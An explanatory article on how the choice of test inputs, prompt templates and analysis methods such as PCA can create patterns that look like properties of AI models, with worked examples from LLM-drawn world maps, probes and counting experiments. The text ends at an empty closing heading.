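# When the choice of test inputs creates patterns that look like properties of an AI model

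## How a set of test inputs can create a pattern

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn their behavior from huge amounts of text. No programmer wrote the rules they follow, and nobody can tell from the program itself what a model will do or how it arrives at an answer. Researchers therefore study these models, and related models that process images, much as experimental psychologists study people. They choose some inputs, record how the model responds, and report any regularities they find as facts about the model. But sometimes a regularity comes from the choice of inputs, and another researcher who made an equally reasonable choice would have found a different pattern or none.

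### Studying a model from outside and from inside

The simplest studies look only at a model's answers. A researcher might give the model a few hundred arithmetic problems and count the correct solutions, or give it a personality questionnaire and tally the choices. These studies are limited because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes, several different accounts of what a model is doing can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well.

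This is one reason researchers also look inside the model. Each layer of a network turns an input into a long list of numbers called activations. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers usually train a probe, a simple and usually linear predictor, to read a property from them. To build a probe for the tone of film reviews, a researcher runs several hundred reviews through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and labels each review positive or negative. A standard fitting procedure then finds weights that make the weighted sum of the activations high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. If the probe also works on reviews that weren't used in the fitting, the researcher concludes that the layer carries information about tone. A simpler method skips the fitting and measures along the difference between the average activations on two contrasting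 groups of prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes of this kind.

Researchers observe a model's answers or activations only on a query set, which is the set of inputs they give it in the study. Their conclusions nearly always cover more than those inputs. Someone who tests a model on 500 lists of fruit wants to learn how it counts, and someone who probes it on 1,000 film reviews wants to learn how it represents tone. The inputs that a conclusion is meant to cover are the intended population, and the query set is a small and rarely random part of it.

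### Structure and artifacts

Structure is a regularity in a model's answers or activations that comes from the model and holds across the intended population of inputs. An artifact of the query set is a pattern that only looks like structure. A pattern is an artifact if it changes or disappears when researchers redraw the inputs from the same population, or if it also appears when they run the same analysis on a system known to lack the claimed property.

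Interpreting results from redrawn test inputs takes some judgment, because every measured number shifts a little on a fresh draw. A score that moves from 61 to 63 percent reflects ordinary sampling error, but a trend that reverses suggests that the original trend came from the choice of inputs.

Some artifacts remain however many times researchers redraw the test inputs, which is why the comparison system matters. Suppose a probe distinguishes questions from statements, and every question in the intended population ends in a question mark. The probe will still work on new questions from that population. But a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would probably support the same probe, because the question mark is already in the input.

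Such artifacts can come from the spacing and density of the inputs, the wording around them, or the choice of items or dataset.

### Spacing and density

Many query sets are grids, with inputs spaced at regular intervals along one or more variables, such as every second degree of latitude. Grids are easy to build and plot, but they are prone to what engineers call aliasing, in which a fast variation sampled at too wide an interval appears as a false slow pattern. Aliasing is why the spokes of a wagon wheel can seem to creep backwards in films.

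The false pattern is entirely predictable. The instrument maker NI gives the rule: the apparent frequency is the distance from the true frequency to the nearest multiple of the sampling frequency. In symbols,

apparent frequency = | f − k · fₛ |

where f is the true frequency, fₛ is the number of samples per unit, and k is the whole number that brings k · fₛ closest to f. Only frequencies below half of fₛ come through correctly, so a grid needs more than two points per cycle.

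The University of Pennsylvania teaches the reason with a tone of 500 cycles per second, sampled 600 times per second. Sample number n falls at time n/600, so its value is cos(2π · 500n/600), or cos(2πn − 2π · 100n/600). Since n is a whole number, 2πn is a whole number of turns and can be dropped. The cosine of an angle equals the cosine of its negative, so the value is cos(2π · 100n/600), the same as for a tone of 100 cycles per second. Taking more samples at the same rate does not help distinguish the two tones, because they agree at every sample.

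The same argument applies to variables other than time. For example, a model's response to a number might equal the number's last digit, so that it climbs from 0 to 9 and starts again, with a period of 10. A researcher who queries every ninth number, starting with 0, 9, 18, 27 and 36, will record 0, 9, 8, 7, 6, down to 1 at the number 81 and 0 at 90, and then 9 again at 99. On a plot this is a smooth decline that repeats every 90. The formula gives the same period, since the true frequency is 1/10, the sampling frequency is 1/9, and the difference between them is 1/90. The plot shows a decline even though the real response rises within each ten.

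Other step sizes mislead in other ways. The model looks constant when queried every 10 units from 0, because 0, 10, 20 and 30 all end in the same digit. Querying every 2 units from 0 correctly shows the climb through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, but it hides any difference between odd and even numbers because it never tests an odd number. A step of 7 gives 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3, which is very different from the decline seen at a step of 9. A researcher who redraws the inputs this way would therefore see that the 90-unit cycle fails the redrawing test.

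Density distorts results through averages. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, count how often a given word appears in a list containing only two different words. They generated 500 new random lists for each condition and list length, and varied details that should not matter. The table gives the percentage of correct counts.

| List length | Question before list, mango/peach | Same, but airedale/aspidistra | Same, but mango/peach mixed 70:30 | List before question, mango/peach |
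|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |

The model's accuracy in the first condition averaged about 45 percent over all five lengths and about 75 percent over the two shortest. Both averages are correct, so any single figure for the model's counting accuracy is meaningful only with the lengths it covers.

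### Template and selection

A template is the fixed wording and layout around the part of a prompt that varies. In the last column of the table, Ball and colleagues changed only the template, placing the list before the question instead of after it. At length 20, this raised accuracy from 48.2 to 76.2 percent. Researchers who used only one of these templates would have reported one figure as the model's ability, and their data would not have shown that the other template gave a different result.

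Templates also affect questionnaires. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality inventories to 13 small language models, instructing each to answer as one of five distinct characters. For every character, they prepared five equivalent versions of the character description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols that label the answer options. They measured how far each kind of change shifted the distribution of answers. If the inventories measure personality, the character should affect the answers most. In most of the models, however, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the character description or the item did. For a substantial share of items, the equivalent rewordings together accounted for more than half of the explained variation, more than the characters did.

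Selection is the choice of the content that goes into the template, or of the dataset it comes from. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* explains that in experiments with people, time is short and participants get tired, so experimenters pick some items from a larger pool. AI models don't get tired, but AI researchers also tend to use whatever dataset is at hand or whatever words come to mind. In the counting experiment, replacing mango and peach with airedale and aspidistra cut accuracy on lists of 20 words from 48.2 to 29.6 percent. The 70:30 mixture made the task harder for lists of up to 20 words and easier for lists of 30 or 40, and the differences were statistically significant at every length. Two researchers who each tested a single length could therefore have published opposite findings about whether uneven lists are harder to count. For a person, counting mangoes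 and counting airedales is the same task, but Ball and colleagues conclude that such intuitions are a very unreliable guide to which changes won't affect a language model's performance.

### Why more questions of the same kind do not help

A bigger sample would not remove the difference between templates. With N independent trials and a success rate q, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N). For the 48.2 percent figure, with 500 lists, that is about 4.4 percentage points. Ten thousand lists would reduce it to about 1 point, but the result from the other template would still be 28 points away. The formula accounts only for variation from the random choice of lists, so if the template also matters, it gives only a lower bound on the true margin.

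Psychologists had this argument in 1973, when Herbert Clark criticized his colleagues in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* for treating the handful of words in an experiment as if they were the whole language. Clark used a thought experiment that Edmund Coleman proposed in 1964 and that Ball and colleagues retell. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter draws a random set of each, tests many participants on them, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results may well replicate with new participants, as long as each experimenter keeps the same words. Some words are easier than others, so each result reflects the words chosen rather than a general difference between nouns and verbs.

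Statisticians call an effect random when they treat the items in a study as a sample from a larger population, and fixed when they treat them as the only items of interest. Psychologists routinely treated their participants as a sample, but Clark complained that they did not do the same for the words in their studies, although their conclusions were about language.

A little algebra shows why extra participants cannot repair this. Say that n people each respond to m words. Leaving aside constant factors, the squared uncertainty of the noun-verb difference is

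P/n + S/m + E/(nm)

where P is the variation between people, S is the variation between words, and E is the remaining noise. As n grows, the first and last terms shrink toward zero, but S/m stays where it is. An analysis that ignores S will report an uncertainty that keeps shrinking, so it grows more overconfident with every participant added. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, confirmed this in simulated brain-imaging experiments with moderate variation between stimuli. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, a correct analysis gave standardized effects 17 percent smaller, on average, than the usual one. With 64 participants and only 16 stimuli, they were 67 percent smaller.

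In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no true effect. They found that, in extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among participants or only among items gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Clark's warning did not end the problem. Westfall and colleagues checked 100 published brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 of them called for generalizing beyond the stimuli used, yet they knew of no such study that had treated both participants and stimuli as samples. Yarkoni later argued in *The generalizability crisis* that researchers also neglect variation among tasks and research sites.

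In a study of a language model, extra lists in the same wording correspond to extra participants, and the template corresponds to the words. A study with a single template has m = 1, so averaging does not reduce the variation between templates, and there is no way to estimate that variation from the data. Noël reached the same conclusion for probes, where varying the prompts could repair the measurement but collecting more test items could not. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) likens most prompting studies to the experiments Clark criticized, and warns that taking one output as representative of a prompt can make the effect of wording look larger than it is.

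### Null baselines and permutation tests

A null baseline is the result of running the same analysis on a system or data constructed without the claimed structure. A common choice is the same network with random weights, though *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives for different questions. If a probe does as well on the random network as on the trained one, its success is not evidence that training produced the structure.

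In a permutation test, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels or pairings, for instance by randomly reassigning "positive" and "negative" among the film reviews, and reruns the analysis each time. If b out of B shuffles give a result at least as strong as the real one, the estimated probability of seeing so strong a result without any real relation is (b + 1)/(B + 1). If none of 20 shuffles gives such a result, the estimate is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Because every shuffle reuses the same inputs, a low probability does not show that the pattern extends beyond the query set.

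## Maps of the Earth drawn from a language model

Researchers have drawn recognizable world maps using only a language model's answers to questions about coordinates, and also using a model's activations when it reads place names. Both kinds of map depend partly on which coordinates or names the researchers chose, but that choice cannot explain all of the geography in either.

### Asking about land and water, point by point

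In August 2025 a blogger who writes as Henry published *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*. Henry asked a model separately about each point on a grid covering the globe, in most cases with points every two degrees of latitude and longitude. He wrote the coordinates in the form "x° S, y° W" and told the model to answer only "Land" if the location was over land and "Water" if it was over water. A full map at this spacing takes 90 × 180 = 16,200 questions, and halving the spacing quadruples the number.

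Such a map is practical because the model is allowed to answer with only one of two words, so one number per point is enough. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), a study of where a language model's output switches from one answer to another, points out that a model with a vocabulary of V tokens (words and pieces of words) has V^N possible answers of length N, which is far too many to chart.

Some models report how probable each possible next token is. For these, Henry took the probabilities of "Land" and "Water" and rescaled them to add up to 1:

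land score = P(Land) / (P(Land) + P(Water))

Other models, including Anthropic's Claude and most of Google's Gemini series, do not provide these probabilities. Henry usually asked them each question four times, with random sampling switched on, and used the share of "Land" answers as the score. He plotted the scores as shades on a rectangular map where every degree takes up the same space.

The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with 500 million parameters, answered "Land" for every location. A model with 1.5 billion parameters put land mainly in the northeast and water mainly in the southwest. At 7 billion parameters, the map had separate blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania belong, and Africa and South America became recognizable in the next map. The best of the large models produced sharp coastlines.

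Henry reasoned that if a small model had memorized individual locations, its map should have spikes of land around cities, which texts mention most often. The maps instead had broad, smooth ellipses, which Henry took as a sign that the models have some internal notion of geographical distance and treat continents as units. Small models from different companies also produced similar blobs, so Henry suspected that they share one primitive picture of the globe.

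### What the grid contributes

The rectangular layout gives the polar regions a much larger share of the map than they have of the Earth's surface. The regions beyond 60° north and south cover about 13 percent of the Earth (1 − sin 60°). They span 60 of the 180 degrees of latitude, so they fill a third of the map and account for 5,400 of the 16,200 questions. The area beyond 70° S alone fills 11 percent of the map but covers 3 percent of the Earth.

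The uneven coverage doesn't make any single answer wrong, and Henry acknowledged it in a footnote. But Henry also invited readers to notice which models recognize Antarctica, and a reader who judges the maps by eye will give that region several times its real weight. Henry deliberately did not score the maps, so readers can only judge them by eye, and impressions differ. Henry was puzzled by the Gemini maps, for instance, while the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a link post also titled *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, picked one of them as an example of the better results.

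Sampling also adds texture to these maps. Four answers per point can only give a land score of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, so the maps have five shades. If the model's true probability of answering "Land" is p, the point appears as solid land with probability p⁴, which is 41 percent for p = 0.8. For p = 0.5, one point in eight looks completely certain, as either land or water. Neighboring points with identical probabilities can therefore get different shades, which makes a smooth region look speckled. Henry asked Claude Opus only once per point because it was expensive, which leaves two shades.

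Henry also tried eight answers per point on one Gemini model and remarked that the extra samples did not smooth the map. But going from four answers to eight only cuts the typical random error at p = 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.18, which would be hard to see on the map. It is still unclear how much of the speckle comes from the model.

Henry pointed out the clearest artifact, a large cross on one of the Qwen maps. It consists of the points where latitude and longitude are the same number, such as 30° N, 30° E. No coast or mountain range follows the cross, which runs through Egypt in one quadrant and the open Atlantic in another.

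The grid makes such points common. Two of the 180 points in each row, or one in 90, have a longitude that matches the latitude. If Henry had drawn coordinates at random to two decimal places, the rate would have been one in 18,000, and the cross would not have appeared.

The model's reaction to a repeated number may still be real, even though it has nothing to do with geography. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variation in the ratings, the number of digit edits needed to turn one number into the other explained about 21 percent, and the two together explained 73 percent. So the models treat a number partly as a string of characters, and two identical strings in one prompt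 could well affect the answer. Nobody has tested whether this causes the cross.

A 2-degree grid counted from zero also contains only even numbers. This could matter because *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to particular patterns in the numbers of an arithmetic problem, including whether the first number is even. If a model also treated even and odd degrees differently in the land question, the grid would hide the difference through aliasing.

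The way people write numbers could also leave straight lines on a map. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, note that nearby coordinates can differ in several tokens while distant ones share many. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of numbers are distorted where the number of digits changes, as between 98 and 100. On a land-water map, a similar distortion would follow the meridians at 100° E and 100° W.

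One commenter on Henry's post doubted that the models were using anything like a remembered map, and suggested asking them to draw one with unusual grid lines, such as every 7 degrees. The same spacing would help with Henry's own questions, because multiples of 7 alternate between odd and even and end in every digit. But the cross would still appear, because the grid would include points with matching coordinates, such as 7° N, 7° E and 14° N, 14° E. The map would also have only about a twelfth as many points.

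### What the prompt contributes

Henry wrote that the exact phrasing did not matter much, but the post does not compare maps made with different phrasings. Phrasing probably has some effect. Suppose the logarithm of P(Land)/P(Water) is g + b, where g is a geographic part that varies from point to point and b is a constant that depends on how strongly the prompt favors the word "Land". The coastline then runs wherever g + b = 0. Raising b moves every coast outward, as if the sea level had dropped, even if g stays the same.

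The size of a continent on the map depends on b as well as on g, so a large Australia doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model "thinks Australia is huge", as one commenter put it. Another commenter compared the difference between two OpenAI maps to turning up the contrast of a photograph and then adjusting the brightness. The all-land map from the smallest Qwen model may be an extreme case, in which the model favors the option listed first in the prompt. Repeating the questions with "Water" first would show how much of this comes from the order of the options.

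The letters in the coordinates alone could also produce a crude map. A model that ignored the numbers and responded only to N or S and E or W would divide the world into four rectangles. The second-smallest Qwen model did something close to this. Because the northeast quadrant has more land than any other, such a map would look like the beginning of geographical knowledge.

Another commenter applied the method to the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. The set contains every complex number c for which the values stay bounded when you start from 0 and repeatedly square and add c. The commenter asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to reply 1 if a point was in the set and 0 if it was not, then plotted the probabilities. The picture was disappointing, although its vertical bars lined up with the larger parts of the actual set. An earlier attempt with a longer and slightly different prompt had looked better, but the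 commenter had lost that prompt.

This is only weak evidence that phrasing matters, since there are just two pictures and no repeat runs. The commenter also noticed that the prompt wrote negative values awkwardly, as in "1.5 + -1i". The true set is symmetrical about the horizontal axis, so any difference between the top and bottom halves of the picture would have to come from the model or the notation.

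### The same method on a task without geography

About a year before the land-water maps, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used a very similar method on abstract pairs of numbers. They gave each model a prompt with up to 256 example pairs, each labeled as one of two classes, and asked it to label a new pair. They repeated this for every point on a 50 by 50 grid (2,500 questions per picture) and colored each point by the model's answer.

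In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two classes. Standard statistical classifiers found a smooth boundary, but all six language models, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions with patches of one class inside the other, even with 128 examples. Larger models did not have clearly smoother boundaries. The boundaries also changed when Zhao and colleagues reordered the examples or renamed the classes, and swapping the labels "Foo" and "Bar" flipped predictions.

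The sensitivity to labels is another reason to doubt that Henry's phrasing was neutral. But the fragmentation supports Henry's first inference, because it shows that questioning a model over a grid of number pairs does not automatically produce smooth blobs. The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues' models learned the task from examples in the prompt, whereas the land maps draw on what models learned in training, and the two studies used mostly different models.

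### Which features of the maps survive

The cross is not a geographic feature, and the exact position of the coasts and the speckle in the sampled maps are weak evidence. The rough arrangement of the continents is much harder to explain as an artifact. The hemisphere letters can only produce four rectangles, a bias toward "Land" can only raise or lower the whole map, and oddities in how people write numbers would produce patterns along straight lines or diagonals. None of these would put separate blobs of land near South America and Africa.

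Questions that did not come from a grid also provide independent evidence. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, gave 14 models the coordinates of real cities, written with decimals, and asked which city was there. The models named the right country in 59 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, but the right city in only 1 to 23 percent. This confirms the coarse knowledge that the maps suggest, but only for land, because the benchmark has no points at sea, in deserts or near the poles.

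Truong and colleagues also shifted the coordinates by random amounts of up to about a kilometer and found little change in accuracy, which they took as evidence of general understanding rather than memorized strings. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a kilometer is less than a hundredth of a degree, so the leading digits usually stay the same and a model that had memorized only those would also pass. Their other check is more convincing. Given a city's name and one of its coordinates, the models supplied the other to within a tenth of a degree only 8 percent of the time on average, so they had evidently not memorized a geographic database.

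Smooth blobs could also come from memorized places plus a tendency to give nearby coordinates the same answer. To separate memory from generalization, a researcher has to withhold whole regions from training, which is impossible with a finished commercial model. Chu and colleagues did this by training three open models on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. The models recalled descriptions from the training areas best when given locations as written coordinates, but they did better in the withheld areas with a continuous numerical code in which nearby places have similar values. Henry's questions used written coordinates, so good answers near well-known places are weak evidence of how a model handles the areas between them.

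### Reading coordinates from names

The other kind of map is made from the model's internal activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama-2 models and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude and the year each person died. Other datasets covered places in the United States, places in New York City, artworks and news headlines.

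The usual score for such predictions is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On names outside the probes' training data, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death. The predicted locations form a recognizable world map when plotted. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They concluded that models learn the latter and described their findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

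A later blog post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B with probes that predicted positions on a three-dimensional globe. The average error was 535 miles, measured straight through the Earth, but this figure covers only places whose country the model could name. The author had first removed the others, about 7,000 of the 40,000. In the comments, readers objected that much simpler programs can extract similar maps from statistics about which words occur together.

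### The same map from word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors to test that objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarizes which other words a word tends to appear with. It is the same in every sentence, so "sharp" has one vector whether it describes a pain or a suit. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the same split of the data.

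Three standard sets of word vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, so about half the variance could be explained without a language model. Part of the shortfall arises because an average of word vectors does not identify which person or place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with.

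The table compares the results for names that have such a vector. "Order within country" is the correlation between predicted and true position after subtracting country averages. Paired figures are for latitude and longitude.

| Source of the vectors | R², places | Median error, places | Order within country | R², year of death | Median error, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
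| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors have about the same R² as Pythia for places and come close to Llama-2's R² for years of death. But Pythia's median error for places is half that of the article vectors. This can happen because R² squares the errors, so a few very large errors can outweigh a large improvement in the typical case.

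The objection also applies to newer work. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) orders texts by date. It uses the single vector that a model returns for each whole text and measures the vector's position along a line from early examples to late ones. A planned control uses randomly chosen examples instead. This control can show that an arbitrary line does not sort the texts, but it does not rule out vocabulary as the explanation for the ordering, since vocabulary also changes over time.

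### Why countries and centuries make decoding easy

Word vectors do so well partly because of how the places in the data are distributed. Suppose half the towns in a set lie around 50° N and half around 30° S, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees within each group. Each group's average is 40 degrees from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 40² = 1,600 and the variance within them is 5² = 25. A probe that can identify only a town's group will reach an R² of 1,600/1,625, or about 0.98, even though it can't determine which of two neighboring towns is farther north.

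The real data are similar. Barenholtz calculated that differences between countries account for 96 percent of the variance in latitude and 97 percent in longitude, and that differences between centuries account for 99.6 percent of the variance in year of death. Ordinary words distinguish countries well because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. In the word vectors, names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places to "ucla" and "purdue".

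Truong and colleagues found that language models given only the names of two cities placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. When the prompt included the cities' coordinates, the models correctly answered that Portland is farther north.

Most of the language models' advantage over word vectors also came from putting names in the right country or century. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this erased all detail within countries.

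Redrawing the names at random does not expose the problem, because the same sorting also works for new names from the same countries. Barenholtz therefore withheld one continent at a time from the probes' training. Every set of vectors then did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2's had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. A linear probe might fail this test even if the model had a good map, since a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data. When whole periods were withheld, the language models kept a small advantage. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the word and article vectors all scored below zero.

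### What the language models add

One of Barenholtz's results suggests that the model also represents geography within countries. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's overall R² was close to zero, as expected, but its predictions correlated with true positions within countries at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. The original probe probably captured less of this detail because errors between countries dominated its training. When Barenholtz also removed the word-vector information, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so a linear probe could not get most of this local ordering from averaged word vectors.

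Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even on new names, cannot by itself distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations. This leaves open whether language models have such internal models. The article vectors also had an advantage because they already specify what each name refers to and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. The largest language model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones might generalize better to a missing continent.

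The land-water maps partly avoid the word-association problem, because a prompt like "30° N, 30° E" contains no place name. For probes, Barenholtz recommends testing items whose location or date differs from what their names suggest, such as Moscow, Idaho.

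## Circles and waves in the representations of ordered concepts

When researchers plot a language model's activations for the twelve months, the months fall on a circle in calendar order. Years and numbers lie along an open, rippled curve. The usual plotting method produces similar shapes for almost any list of items that change gradually from one to the next, so these shapes may not reveal anything specific about how the model organizes time and quantity.

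### Principal component analysis

The activations for a single word can consist of thousands of numbers, so the twelve months are twelve points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes the differences between these points using a few directions. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first principal component as the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. A researcher can plot the months in two dimensions using their positions along the first two components.

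The calculation needs only the similarities between items. The researcher subtracts the average vector from all twelve, then takes every pair of vectors, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. This gives a 12 × 12 table S, with large entries for items that point the same way. PCA then looks for patterns v, with one number per item, that the table reproduces up to a constant factor:

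Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ vⱼ = λ vᵢ

Such a pattern v is an eigenvector, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue measures how much variance lies along the corresponding component, and v gives the items' relative positions on it. Two models with different vectors therefore produce the same plot if their similarity tables match.

### Twelve items on a ring

Suppose twelve items are evenly spaced around a ring, and the similarity between two items halves with each step along the shorter path between them. Item 1 has a similarity of 1 with itself, 1/2 with items 2 and 12, 1/4 with items 3 and 11, and 1/64 with item 7 on the opposite side.

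Now try a cosine wave that fits around the ring k whole times. If an item is at angle θ on this wave, the two items d steps away are at θ + a and θ − a, where a = 30kd degrees. Their values add up to

cos(θ + a) + cos(θ − a) = 2 cos a · cos θ

Each pair of neighbors thus contributes a fixed multiple of the item's own value. The same is true of the item opposite, so the wave is an eigenvector, with

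λₖ = 1 + 2[½ cos 30k° + ¼ cos 60k° + … + (1/32) cos 150k°] + (1/64) cos 180k°

The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 1.98 for waves with one cycle, 0.98 for two cycles and 0.61 for three. Subtracting the average removes only the flat pattern, k = 0. The first two components are therefore one cycle of a cosine and one cycle of a sine, which place the items on a circle. These two components account for 44 percent of the variance, and the two-cycle waves account for another 22 percent. Adding a third component to the plot bends the circle up and down twice, into the shape of a Pringle.

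The calculation uses no information specific to months. A different similarity rule would change the percentages and could change which wave comes first, but the components would still be sines and cosines as long as similarity depends only on distance around the ring.

### Twelve items on a line

The pairing of neighbors breaks down on a line, because the items at the ends have neighbors on one side only. A random walk is an easy case to solve. Let each of twelve points lie one random step from the previous point, in a space with so many dimensions that the steps are practically at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points is then the number of steps between them. PCA gives point t a position on component k proportional to

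cos(180° · k(t − ½)/12)

which is a wave with k half-cycles from one end of the list to the other. The table gives the heights of the first two waves for both examples.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, first | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Ring, second | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.50 |
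| Line, first | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.38 | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.99 |
| Line, second | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.71 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.71 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

On the line, the first component accounts for 62 percent of the variance, the second for 16 percent and the third for 7 percent. Plotting the second against the first gives an arch, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 is a parabola in cos θ. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the same waves for long random walks. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the components closely matched them, even though a random walk is not periodic.

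### Phantom oscillations and horseshoes

The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn called these patterns phantom oscillations in the 2023 paper that Dyer and Kording were commenting on, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Shinn applied PCA to signals that vary smoothly in time or space, and to brief signals that start at slightly different moments. Neuroscientists routinely record both kinds. In each case the components oscillated even when the signals did not, so a researcher could mistake the oscillations for a brain rhythm.

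Random shifts produce waves for the same reason as the ring does. The blogger Konstantin (2012) took a series of 50 random levels, each held for five time points, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. Values shifted off one end of the series wrap around to the other, so the similarity between any two time points across the copies depends only on how far apart they are. The components are therefore again sines and cosines.

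*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the signs of phantom oscillations. They appear at several frequencies, each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Recording new data does not expose them as artifacts, because the new signals are just as smooth as the old ones.

Dyer and Kording compare PCA of smooth data to a filter that keeps only slow changes. Many different signals look alike after such filtering, and many different datasets have similar principal components. They conclude that any one result is compatible with "a large family of potential realities". More flexible methods can help, but they also produce false patterns. For example, jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations, has found them in data that contain none.

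Statisticians had long known the arch as the horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyzes one in the 2005 roll-call votes of the US House of Representatives. It shows that horseshoes arise when the data have a hidden order but the similarities are informative only for nearby items, so that two distant items look about as different as two very distant ones. Such a horseshoe reflects a real order, but its curve doesn't correspond to a second property of the legislators.

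In genetics, similar patterns led to a long dispute about prehistory. Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues interpreted gradients in maps of European principal components as traces of ancient population expansions. As *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens later showed that similar gradients can arise without any expansion if people resemble their neighbors genetically. Other researchers then simulated farmers spreading across Europe and found that the gradients often ran at right angles to the direction of the spread, so the obvious reading of the map could be wrong even where an expansion did happen. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) introduces a version of PCA that models the resemblance between neighbors separately.

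### What the list of items determines

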